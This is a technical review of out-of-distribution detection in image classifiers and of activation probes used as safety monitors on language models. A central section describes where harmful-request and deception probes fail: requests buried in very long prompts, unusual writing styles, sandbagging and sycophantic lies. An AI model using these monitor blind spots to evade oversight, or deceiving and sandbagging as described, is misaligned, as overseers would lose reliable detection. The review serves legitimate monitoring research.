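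The benchmark results are stronger evidence. Rabinowitz and colleagues set each detector's threshold on validation images, then tested it on a mixture of known and unknown images. A response counted as correct if it labelled a known image correctly or rejected an unknown one. COSTARR had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of five networks and four collections of unknown images, including NINCO, which was designed to exclude ImageNet classes. PostMax, the best earlier method, divides the largest logit by the norm of the activations.

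| Network | Highest softmax probability | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR computes its score from a trained network's activations and weights, without retraining, so the information it adds was already in the network. But its test results also depend on whether known images are labeled correctly, so they don't measure out-of-distribution detection alone.

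It is less clear that small weights are the main reason for the improvement. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested parts of the score separately, using a measure that combines accuracy on known images with rejection of unknown ones across all thresholds. With ResNet-50 on NINCO, the original activations alone scored 0.681, the weighted products alone 0.365, and the full method 0.699, which fits the hypothesis that small weights are the main reason. But with Hiera-H, the activations scored 0.809, the weighted products 0.807, the full method 0.812, and PostMax 0.784. The weighted products did almost as well as the full method even though the small weights had already reduced the neglected activations. One possible explanation is that adding the products into a single logit also loses information. For example, the products (8, 0) and (4, 4) give the same logit, but comparing each pattern with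 the class average would distinguish them.

### Preserving distances during training

If the activations lack the necessary information, the remedy has to change the network. In 2020 and 2021, researchers tried to prevent feature collapse during training with a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much a network can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs:

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

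Here d(x₁, x₂) is the distance between two inputs, and d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) is the distance between their activations. K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same activations. The upper limit prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the activations, which could make the network less reliable on new examples.

The two-input unit with w₂ = 0 breaks the lower limit. The inputs (2, 0) and (2, 3) are 3 apart, but both give an activation of 2. If K_L were 0.5, their activations would have to differ by at least 1.5.

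One way to encourage this property is to combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input x to the layer's computation g(x), so the output is x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the limit is 0.5, the outputs are between 0.5 and 1.5 times as far apart as the inputs. If the limit is 1 or more, g(x) could equal −x, which would cancel the input.

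van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of 3 in their method, DUE, because it was the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. At that setting, this argument no longer guarantees that different inputs have different activations. They also acknowledge that the steps that reduce an image's resolution are not bi-Lipschitz. In practice, the method discourages feature collapse without ruling it out.

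DUE attaches a Gaussian process to the constrained network. SNGP, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, does the same with a different approximation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a weakness in that approximation when they tested both methods on a simple one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was uncertain in the gap. With a million, it was as certain there as near the data, while DUE remained uncertain. So even when a network preserves distances, the method applied to its activations can still give poor uncertainty estimates.

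In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues proposed a simpler method, DDU. They trained an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's activations. DDU treats an input as unfamiliar if its activations are improbable under all of these distributions.

These methods did well on small photographs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.958 for DUE and 0.940 for SNGP in separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. An ordinary classifier with the same basic architecture reached 0.932, so DUE's changes added only 0.026. Mukhoti and colleagues report 0.979 for DDU, against 0.944 for an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet-O, a much harder test for ImageNet classifiers, DDU reached only 0.594 with one network and 0.632 with another, compared with about 0.51 and 0.50 for ordinary classifiers.

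Later tests cast doubt on how much the constraint itself helps. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) varied its strength in several methods, including SNGP and DDU. They found that its strength was not strongly related to how well the methods detected OOD inputs or predicted the network's mistakes. They suggest that the problem is measuring the distance between inputs pixel by pixel, as these methods do. Preserving such distances doesn't necessarily preserve the differences that matter, because moving an object slightly can change many pixels, while replacing a small object with an unfamiliar one may change only a few.

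*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) found that the constraint reduced feature collapse, but mostly because of the residual connections, which many ordinary networks already have. The constraint improved OOD detection for networks trained on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference for CIFAR-100 and a collection of medical images. It also made networks less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. For example, preserving colour in the activations can help a detector notice coloured digits, but it made a network trained on ordinary MNIST digits worse at recognising them.

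Spectral normalisation might even cause some collapse. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that a low limit on how much a network can stretch distances pulls activations towards their average. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a detector can rescale the distances if they all shrink by the same proportion.

### How much is missing?

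Training on broader data seems to add more useful information than the constraint does. Charpentier and colleagues compared several ways of pretraining a DUE network for CIFAR-100. The network's average OOD detection score across five datasets was 80.0 with no pretraining, 81.7 with pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 90.2 with pretraining on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues also found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, made networks much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images but hardly changed their accuracy on ImageNet. These networks had already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes, so the result is a poor guide to how they would handle truly new inputs. It does suggest that learning features for a class makes that class easier to detect later.

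Even very broad training leaves some error. Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on twelve networks of different sizes, the largest being ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, the irreducible error fell only slowly as the networks grew, and it was still over 5% for the largest. A nonlinear oracle might remove some of that error. It is also unclear how common feature collapse is in such networks. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) reports finding no sufficiently comprehensive study.

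A large gap also remained between the oracle and the best of six practical detectors, and choosing the right directions for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of it. So the activations of large, broadly trained image networks probably contain most of the information needed to detect these images, and a major obstacle is not knowing in advance which directions matter. Missing information is probably a bigger problem for narrow classifiers, such as the one trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks.

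## Do probes on language models fail for the same reason?

A language model trains on text about almost everything, so it is more likely than a narrow image classifier to have a feature for a given topic. But a probe on its activations often learns from only a few hundred examples. When the probe fails on new data, the activations may lack the information it needs, or the probe may have learned to use the wrong feature.

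### How a linear probe learns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at each layer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on these activations to detect harmful requests. For each of 450 labelled requests, Tsatsos took the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens. This gave between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers per request, depending on the model. Tsatsos rescaled each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training requests, then used logistic regression to find a weight for each one. The probe's score for a request is:

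score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of rescaled activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "harmful". Training adjusts only w and b, so the language model stays the same. A penalty on large weights makes the score less likely to depend heavily on a few activations.

This procedure can go wrong even when the activations contain the answer. Suppose a layer has three activations. The first is 1 if the request has a harmful aim, and the other two are 1 if it contains alarming words. In the training data, every harmful request uses alarming words and no harmless one does, so the activations are always (1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0). All three predict harm equally well on this data, so the penalty spreads the weight equally among them. The probe then adds the three numbers and flags any total above 1.5.

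The probe makes no mistakes on the training data. But a question about how to kill a frozen computer program produces the activations (0, 1, 1), and the probe flags it. A harmful request in mild language produces (1, 0, 0), and the probe doesn't flag it. A probe that used only the first activation would classify both correctly.

As in the oracle test for image classifiers, researchers can check whether the activations contain the information by training another probe on the new kind of data or more varied data and seeing whether it works.

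### Harmful requests and alarming words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary instructions and one of two collections of harmful requests. The probes were right at least 98.8% of the time on further examples from the same collections. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests across seven language models.

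These figures depend on the threshold, so they may exaggerate how much worse the probes became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If every score in a new collection is lower, a probe can miss all the harmful requests and still rank them above the harmless ones. Tsatsos found such a shift, with a threshold that caught 90% of harmful requests in one collection catching only 19% to 34% in another.

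Wang and colleagues also tested what the probes were responding to. They had GPT-4o, a language model, replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions from two collections, the probes accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests in their training data were phrased. They had also learned to respond to alarming words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained them.

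When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether requests were harmful, each model classified at least 96.5% of the requests in every collection correctly. The researchers conclude that the probes are at fault. That is probably right, but the models may work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, and the probes read activations produced by the request alone.

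Tsatsos provides more direct evidence with probes trained on XSTest, a collection in which harmful and harmless requests contain the same alarming words. On types of request left out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 across four language models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The activations therefore contained information about harmfulness that simple word patterns did not.

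The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a collection by other researchers, where they scored 0.67 to 0.84 against the classifier's 0.64. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Better training data had stopped them from relying on particular words, but they still partly confused harmful-sounding requests with harmful ones.

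Changing the language model harmed the probes' performance much less than changing the data did. Tsatsos applied each probe, without retraining it, to two later versions of the model it was trained on, one trained for chat and one trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027.

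### From short prompts to very long ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts had the request next to or inside large amounts of computer code and could reach about a million tokens. A linear probe missed 13.7% of the attack requests in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long ones.

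This probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that each score 5, and 100 ordinary tokens that each score −1. The average is 2, so the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 ordinary tokens instead, the average is about −1, so the probe doesn't flag it, even though the harmful tokens still score 5.

Kramár and colleagues compared other ways of combining the scores. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. The windowed version does this within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

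| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

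The two linear probes are trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores afterwards. That change reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the activations of individual tokens must have contained the information needed to detect them. It also caused many more false alarms, because a long prompt contains more ordinary passages that might score highly by chance. The windowed attention probe avoided most of these false alarms without any long prompts in its training data. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost about 22 times as much.

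### Probes that worked on new data

Carefully constructed training data can prevent some of these failures. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, that could lead to serious harm. They used the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and training examples written by GPT-4o.

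When McKenzie and colleagues first had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes requests, it relied too much on certain words to show which were which. They then had it invent varied situations before writing requests about them in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could sort too easily from a few words.

The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six other collections, including medical records and conversations about mental health. Adding just 32 labelled examples from a new collection improved the results, which suggests that the activations contained useful information the original probes did not use.

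One probe still relied partly on particular words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". The probe was also much less useful when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones.

Wiryadi (2026) translated the test conversations into Indonesian, which was not in the probes' training data, and tested similar probes without retraining them. Mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. By comparison, moving from synthetic training examples to realistic conversations reduced performance by 6% to 13%.

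The probes therefore can't have depended mainly on particular English words, but they may have depended on the words' meanings. If a model represents "emergency" and its Indonesian translation, "darurat", in much the same way, a probe that responds too strongly to one will also respond too strongly to the other.

### Why deception probes transfer badly

Probes for deception often score almost perfectly on one dataset and badly on another. Kumar (2026) studied this in four sizes of Gemma 3 in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The probes separated honest answers from answers given when the model was told to lie, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. When the largest model wrote in unusual styles, such as pirate speech, its probe did no better than guessing.

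Kumar then added four of the styles to the probe's training data and tested the probe on four others, where its mean AUROC was 0.983. The language model was the same, so the original probe had failed because its training data were too uniform.

These probes may detect the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. Some of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed, and the probes separated these from honest answers as well as they separated real lies.

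Training on more varied styles also doesn't ensure that a probe works on other kinds of deception. A probe trained on the largest model's false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, which means it usually ranked deceptive and honest answers the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would give 0.853, so the direction it had learned did separate the two groups, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

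Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether they could repair this kind of failure. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on roleplaying scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie. They tested it on three other datasets, including one in which the model reported on trades it had made with inside information and one in which it was told to do badly on some tasks on purpose (sandbagging).

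They first used PCA to find the 100 directions along which the roleplaying activations varied most. Probes trained on each new dataset using only these directions reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the directions contained most of the relevant information.

Yoo and Skapars then searched for a smaller set of components that would help a probe trained on roleplaying to work on a new dataset. At each step, they added the component that most improved the result on labelled examples from that dataset. They selected between 8 and 15 components on average and tested the result on examples not used in the search.

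| Activations used by the roleplaying probe | AUROC on insider-trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen without the new data | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, the original probe already reached 0.874, so there was less to repair.

Finding the best components, like finding the best directions for the Mahalanobis distance, requires labels from the new dataset, which a real detector would not have. To choose components without those labels, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the roleplaying examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model described how the two groups differed and rated how likely that difference was to help detect deception elsewhere. Choosing components by these ratings recovered 78% of the possible improvement on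 insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. Keeping only the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help, which suggests that the probe had mainly learned features specific to roleplaying.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on other kinds. But their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on all of them.

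Ying and colleagues infer that some directions represent truth in general, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show otherwise. But the joint probe might combine several narrow features, each useful on one dataset. In either case, the activations contain the information the probe needs.

The language model's training can still make a good direction harder to find. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The best layer to probe can also vary by task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A probe that reads only one layer can therefore miss information in another.

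### When a linear probe can't read a linear feature

Better training data won't always help a linear probe, because a layer may represent more features than it has activations (superposition). Each feature then adds its own pattern to the activations, and the patterns overlap.

Suppose a layer has one activation and represents two features, each either present or absent. Feature A adds 2 to the activation and feature B adds 1. The activation is 0 if neither is present, 1 for B alone, 2 for A alone and 3 for both, so its value determines which features are present. But a linear probe on a single activation can only apply a threshold, and no threshold separates 1 and 3, where B is present, from 0 and 2, where it is absent.

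The problem may not show up in the training data. If A never occurs there, a threshold of 0.5 detects B perfectly. The first input with A alone then gives 2, and the probe wrongly reports B.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activations are a sum of fixed patterns, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. They are linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover each feature's strength with only a small error. The features in the example are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

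Linear probes provably need more activations, in general, than nonlinear methods to recover the same features. Suppose a layer represents m features, of which at most k are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method can recover the features from k log(m/k) activations, while linear probes need at least (k²/log k) log(m/k).

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. They calculate that a nonlinear method would need about 920 activations and linear probes would need 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not for linear probes.

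These numbers are only suggestive, partly because they leave out the constant factors. The second number also falls outside the conditions of the proof by Garg and colleagues. Their bound for linear probes is proved only for allowed errors larger than √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 here. Feature strengths range only from −1 to 1, so an error that large would make the readings useless. The bound also concerns reading every feature in every combination, while a probe for harmful requests has to read only one feature.

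Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial activations built from known features, leaving some feature combinations out of training. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which looks for a small set of features that explains each input's activations. With up to 500 features, sparse coding was right on about 92% of the new combinations and the linear probe on 83%. When they gave sparse coding the true feature patterns, it was right on about 97%.

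Sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6% on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, but this test didn't include new combinations. Superposition could explain some failures of real probes, though there is little direct evidence that it does. If superposition is the cause, the information is still in the activations, and researchers need a different kind of probe to read it.

### Hallucination detectors

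Missing information is a more plausible explanation for failures to detect hallucinations, which are statements that a language model makes up or that its source text doesn't support. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors that use a model's internal computations. Its main dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers that people have checked against source documents.

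RAGTruth combines three tasks with very different rates of hallucination. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 86% when the model turned structured data into text, 52% when it answered questions and 46% when it wrote summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the answer and flags everything from the data-to-text task. This rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a leading detector.

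ReDeEP's results on the separate tasks suggest that it had mostly learned the same shortcut. Its AUROC was 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries, all lower than its overall score. The overall score can be higher because it also compares answers from different tasks, and a detector can rank many of those pairs correctly just by recognising the task. A linear probe could identify the data-to-text task perfectly from the activations.

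Detectors trained on RAGTruth did little better than guessing on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. A linear probe, for example, had an AUROC of 0.51. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

Although the results so far resemble the other cases of narrow training data, these probes also did badly on the task they were trained on, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.60. In another comparison, the linear probe reached 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks. For deception, by contrast, training on the new dataset raised AUROC to at least 0.87.

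The activations may therefore contain only a weak signal of whether an answer is a hallucination. Dubanowska and colleagues also tried random forests, which can learn nonlinear patterns, but these did not do consistently better. A weak signal would make sense if the model often doesn't detect its own mistakes. For example, if it misreads a document and writes a false summary, it may represent the false claim in the same way as a true one.

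Other explanations remain possible. The labels may contain errors, or the probes may have been trained on the wrong layers or on too few examples. "Hallucination" also covers several kinds of mistake, which may not share any feature.

Only the failures in hallucination detection give much support to the claim that the activations lack the information a probe needs. When probes failed on unusual writing styles, long prompts and new kinds of deception, other probes recovered most of the lost performance from the same models' activations, so the failures were mainly due to bad training or design of the probes. This is probably also true of the failures on harmful requests, although no probe has yet fully separated requests that are harmful from those that only sound harmful. None of the experiments shows a language model giving unfamiliar and familiar inputs nearly the same activations, as some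 narrow image classifiers do.

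## What does a gradient contain that an activation does not?

When a layer gives the same activations for a familiar input and an unfamiliar one, the gradient for that layer's weights can still differ because it depends on the values entering the layer as well as those leaving it.

### Error signal times input

Take a layer whose outputs are yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is one of the layer's inputs and Wᵢⱼ is the weight from that input to output i. Raising Wᵢⱼ slightly raises yᵢ by xⱼ times as much and affects the loss L in no other way. The gradient entry for that weight is therefore:

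∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ × xⱼ, where δᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ

The backward pass computes the error signal δᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes with output i. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) writes the whole gradient as the column of error signals multiplied by the row of inputs. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) points out that the same rule holds for any fully connected layer. After the first layer, the inputs are the previous layer's activations.

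In the earlier two-input unit with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the familiar input (2, 0) and the unfamiliar input (2, 3) both give a = 2. But the gradient of a with respect to the weights is the input itself, so it is (2, 0) for the familiar input and (2, 3) for the unfamiliar one. If the target for a is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the error signal a − 1 is 1 for both inputs, so the loss gradients are also (2, 0) and (2, 3).

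Every training input has x₂ = 0, so every training gradient has 0 as its second component, and no combination of training gradients can produce the 3. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) describes methods that use this fact to protect what a network learned earlier when it is trained on a series of tasks. They remove the part of each new gradient that lies along earlier inputs and update the weights with the rest. For (2, 3) the rest is (0, 3), which changes only w₂ and so does not alter the unit's output on the training data.

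One training step shows why researchers connect gradients with missing features. If the step subtracts 0.05 times the gradient for (2, 3) from the weights, they become 0.9 and −0.15. The unit then outputs 1.8 for (2, 0) and 1.35 for (2, 3), so the two inputs no longer produce the same activation.

### When the gradient misses the new property

The input, the weights and the target determine the gradient, so it adds no information that the raw input lacks. A detector that used x₂ directly would catch (2, 3) just as well. The gradient has an advantage only over the activations of the same layer, and a detector that also uses the previous layer's activations already has one of the gradient's two factors. If gradients are useful in practice, it must be because the error signal helps pick out which of thousands of inputs matter, or because the gradient conveniently combines information from many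 layers.

A loss gradient is also zero when the error signal is zero. If the target for a were 2, both gradients would be (0, 0). The gradient for the weights leading into a ReLU unit is zero when the unit is switched off, as with unit A in the cat-and-dog network.

The last layer's gradient depends on the network's input only through the activations that layer receives, so it cannot recover a difference that an earlier layer dropped. Suppose the network multiplies a by a final weight v to get a logit. The gradient for v is the error signal times a, and a is the same for (2, 0) and (2, 3).

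Even the gradient for the whole network can miss a property that would need two new connections in a row. Suppose x₂ is the output of an earlier unit, x₂ = u × r, where r is the new property and weight decay has reduced both u and w₂ to 0. The gradient for w₂ is the error signal times x₂, which is 0. The gradient for u is the error signal times w₂ times r, which is also 0. The network would respond to r only if both weights changed. A gradient measures the effect of small changes to single weights, which can be very different from the total change a network would need.

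Many gradient scores also keep only the gradient's size. For a fully connected layer, the squared norm of one input's gradient is the squared norm of the layer's inputs times the squared norm of its error signals. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) credits this shortcut to Goodfellow. With a target of 1, it gives 4 for (2, 0) and 13 for (2, 3), so size separates these two inputs. But the familiar input (2.46, 0) has an error signal of 1.46 and a gradient of about (3.6, 0). This gradient is about the same size as the one for (2, 3), so only direction distinguishes them.

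*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), which uses gradient norms to choose useful training examples, argues that differences in norm between examples come mostly from the final layer's error signal. If so, a large gradient may reflect the network's output more than any feature the network lacks.

### Gradients as the change an anomaly would require

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology made the best-known case for gradients in a series of papers from 2020 onwards. Kwon and colleagues began with autoencoders. In their illustration, one trained on handwritten 0s is given a 5 and reproduces the curves at the top and bottom but not the straight edges between them.

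The usual anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the image and its reproduction. Kwon and colleagues argue that the gradient of this error is more informative because it has a direction as well as a size, and because every layer has its own gradient. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2024) phrase the idea as "How much model update is required by the input?" in *Robust Neural Networks*, a tutorial from the same group.

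A detector can use gradient direction only if the gradients for familiar inputs point in similar directions, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. In the two-input unit with a target of 1, the input (2, 0) gives the gradient (2, 0), but the input (0.5, 0) gives (−0.25, 0), which points the opposite way. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder to align its gradients. They call this method GradCon, short for "gradient constraint".

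At each training step, GradCon computes the reconstruction error and its gradient for each layer of the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds the image. It compares each layer's gradient with the average of that layer's earlier training gradients, using the cosine of the angle between them. The gradient loss is minus the average cosine over the layers, and training minimises:

J = reconstruction error + 0.03 × gradient loss

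The anomaly score for a new image is the same sum with 0.12 in place of 0.03. In the two-input unit, if the average training gradient points along (1, 0), the cosine is 1 for the input (2, 0) and 0.55 for the unfamiliar input (2, 3), so (2, 3) gets the higher gradient loss.

Kwon and colleagues trained each autoencoder on only one CIFAR-10 class and used the other nine classes as anomalies.

| Anomaly score | Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
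|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, ordinary autoencoder | 0.564 |
| Reconstruction error, with GradCon training | 0.554 |
| Gradient loss, with GradCon training | 0.661 |
| Both, with GradCon training | 0.664 |
| OCGAN, the best earlier method | 0.657 |

The gradient loss was much better than the reconstruction error, but only about as good as OCGAN, which uses activations. On MNIST, GradCon scored 0.973 and OCGAN 0.975. But GradCon used a small network, with 27 to 59 times fewer parameters than three other competing methods.

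Much of the improvement over the reconstruction error came from classes on which that error did worse than guessing. With cars as the familiar class, AUROC rose from 0.353 to 0.619, and with trucks from 0.390 to 0.709. With birds, cats and dogs, the gradient loss did slightly worse than the reconstruction error. The comparison doesn't include the gradient loss of an autoencoder trained without the constraint, so it is unclear how much of this information ordinary gradients contain.

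There is some evidence that the gradients of different layers contain different information. On images of traffic signs with a simulated dirty lens, the gradients of single decoder layers gave AUROCs of 0.640 to 0.688, and those of all four layers together gave 0.708.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) also relies on the agreement between gradients to detect OOD inputs. The directions that would raise the predicted class's score stay fairly consistent around a familiar input but conflict with one another around an OOD input. The method suppresses the activations through which these conflicting gradients would raise the network's confidence.

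### Purview and confounding labels

A classifier has no reconstruction error, so its gradient needs another target. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) proposed using a confounding label, which is a label not used in training.

They imagine a classifier for dogs and horses that receives the label "car". If the image is of a familiar kind, the network already has the features to represent it and only has to connect them with the new label. If the image is unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger. Lee and colleagues later used the term "purview" for this missing capacity, meaning the additional features the network would need to represent inputs that differ from its training data.

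The confounding label is usually "all classes at once". Because this label names several classes, the loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and the sigmoid function turns each logit into its own probability. In the cat-and-dog network from the beginning, the logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50. The error signal for each class is its probability minus 1, divided by the number of classes, which gives −0.06 for cat and −0.25 for dog. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so these error signals are never exactly zero.

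The backward pass then computes the gradient for every layer, and the method keeps only the squared norm for each set of weights. The second layer's inputs are 0 and 2, so its squared norm is (0.06² + 0.25²) × 4, or about 0.26. In the first layer, only unit B receives an error signal, −0.06, and the inputs are 1 and 2, so the squared norm is 0.06² × 5, or about 0.02. A separate small network uses these two numbers, instead of the eight gradient entries, to classify the input as familiar or unfamiliar.

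Lee and colleagues also give a formal argument that gradients reveal missing features. They assume that a network's features are all at right angles to one another and that the network combines them linearly, then claim that the gradient of the existing features lies among the missing ones. The two-input unit doesn't fit this claim, because the gradient for (2, 3) has a familiar part, (2, 0), as well as a new part, (0, 3). The method also reduces each layer's gradient to a squared norm, which discards the direction that would distinguish the two parts.

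### Are gradients larger for unfamiliar inputs?

To test the idea, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST digits and gave it MNIST test images, house numbers and several collections of photographs. Gradient norms throughout the network were small for the MNIST digits and much larger for the other images. The activation norms and losses for the MNIST digits overlapped with those for the other images.

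These plots may make gradients look better than they are. They show averages for each class, which hide variation between images. They compare gradients only with the size of the activations, while methods such as Mahalanobis distance use the whole pattern of activations. They also compare digits with photographs, which are very easy to tell apart.

The plots are also weak evidence that the larger gradients come from missing features. In a fully connected layer, if the inputs are about the same size for both kinds of image, a larger gradient must come from a larger error signal. But the plotted layers are convolutional. They apply the same weights at many positions in the image and add up the gradients from each, so the total can also be larger because the contributions from different positions cancel out less. Neither cause requires the image to have a property that was absent from the training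 data.

Lee and colleagues then compared classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As they had predicted, the gap in gradient size between familiar and unfamiliar images was smaller for classifiers trained on more varied data. But the ImageNet classifier labelled only 32% of its test images correctly, compared with 98% for the MNIST one, so its gap may have been smaller partly because it had not learned its training classes well.

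Changing the label made surprisingly little difference. When the label was "all classes at once", gradients from a CIFAR-10 classifier separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.9990. Using the network's top prediction, an ordinary label rather than a confounding one, gave 0.9984. Using the gradient of the largest logit, with no label at all, gave 0.9985. The differences were larger on harder datasets, but the method doesn't require an unfamiliar label.

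### What had the detectors already seen?

Lee and colleagues report that their method improved on the best earlier ones by up to 2.7 percentage points of AUROC for OOD inputs, 19.8 for adversarial inputs and 35.6 for corrupted ones. Their detailed results don't quite match these figures. The largest OOD gain is 6.8 points. The 19.8 points are the lead over Mahalanobis distance on one type of attack, but another method in the same comparison beat Mahalanobis distance, and the lead over that method is 11.9 points. For corrupted images, the 2023 paper gives detection accuracy instead of AUROC, and the largest gain is 28.2 points.

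A bigger problem is that the detector was trained on the same kinds of unfamiliar images it was tested on, such as house numbers. In 2020, Lee and AlRegib collected gradients from the familiar test images and from the unfamiliar ones, then used 40% of them to train the detector, 40% to validate it and 20% to test it. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) used the same split in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

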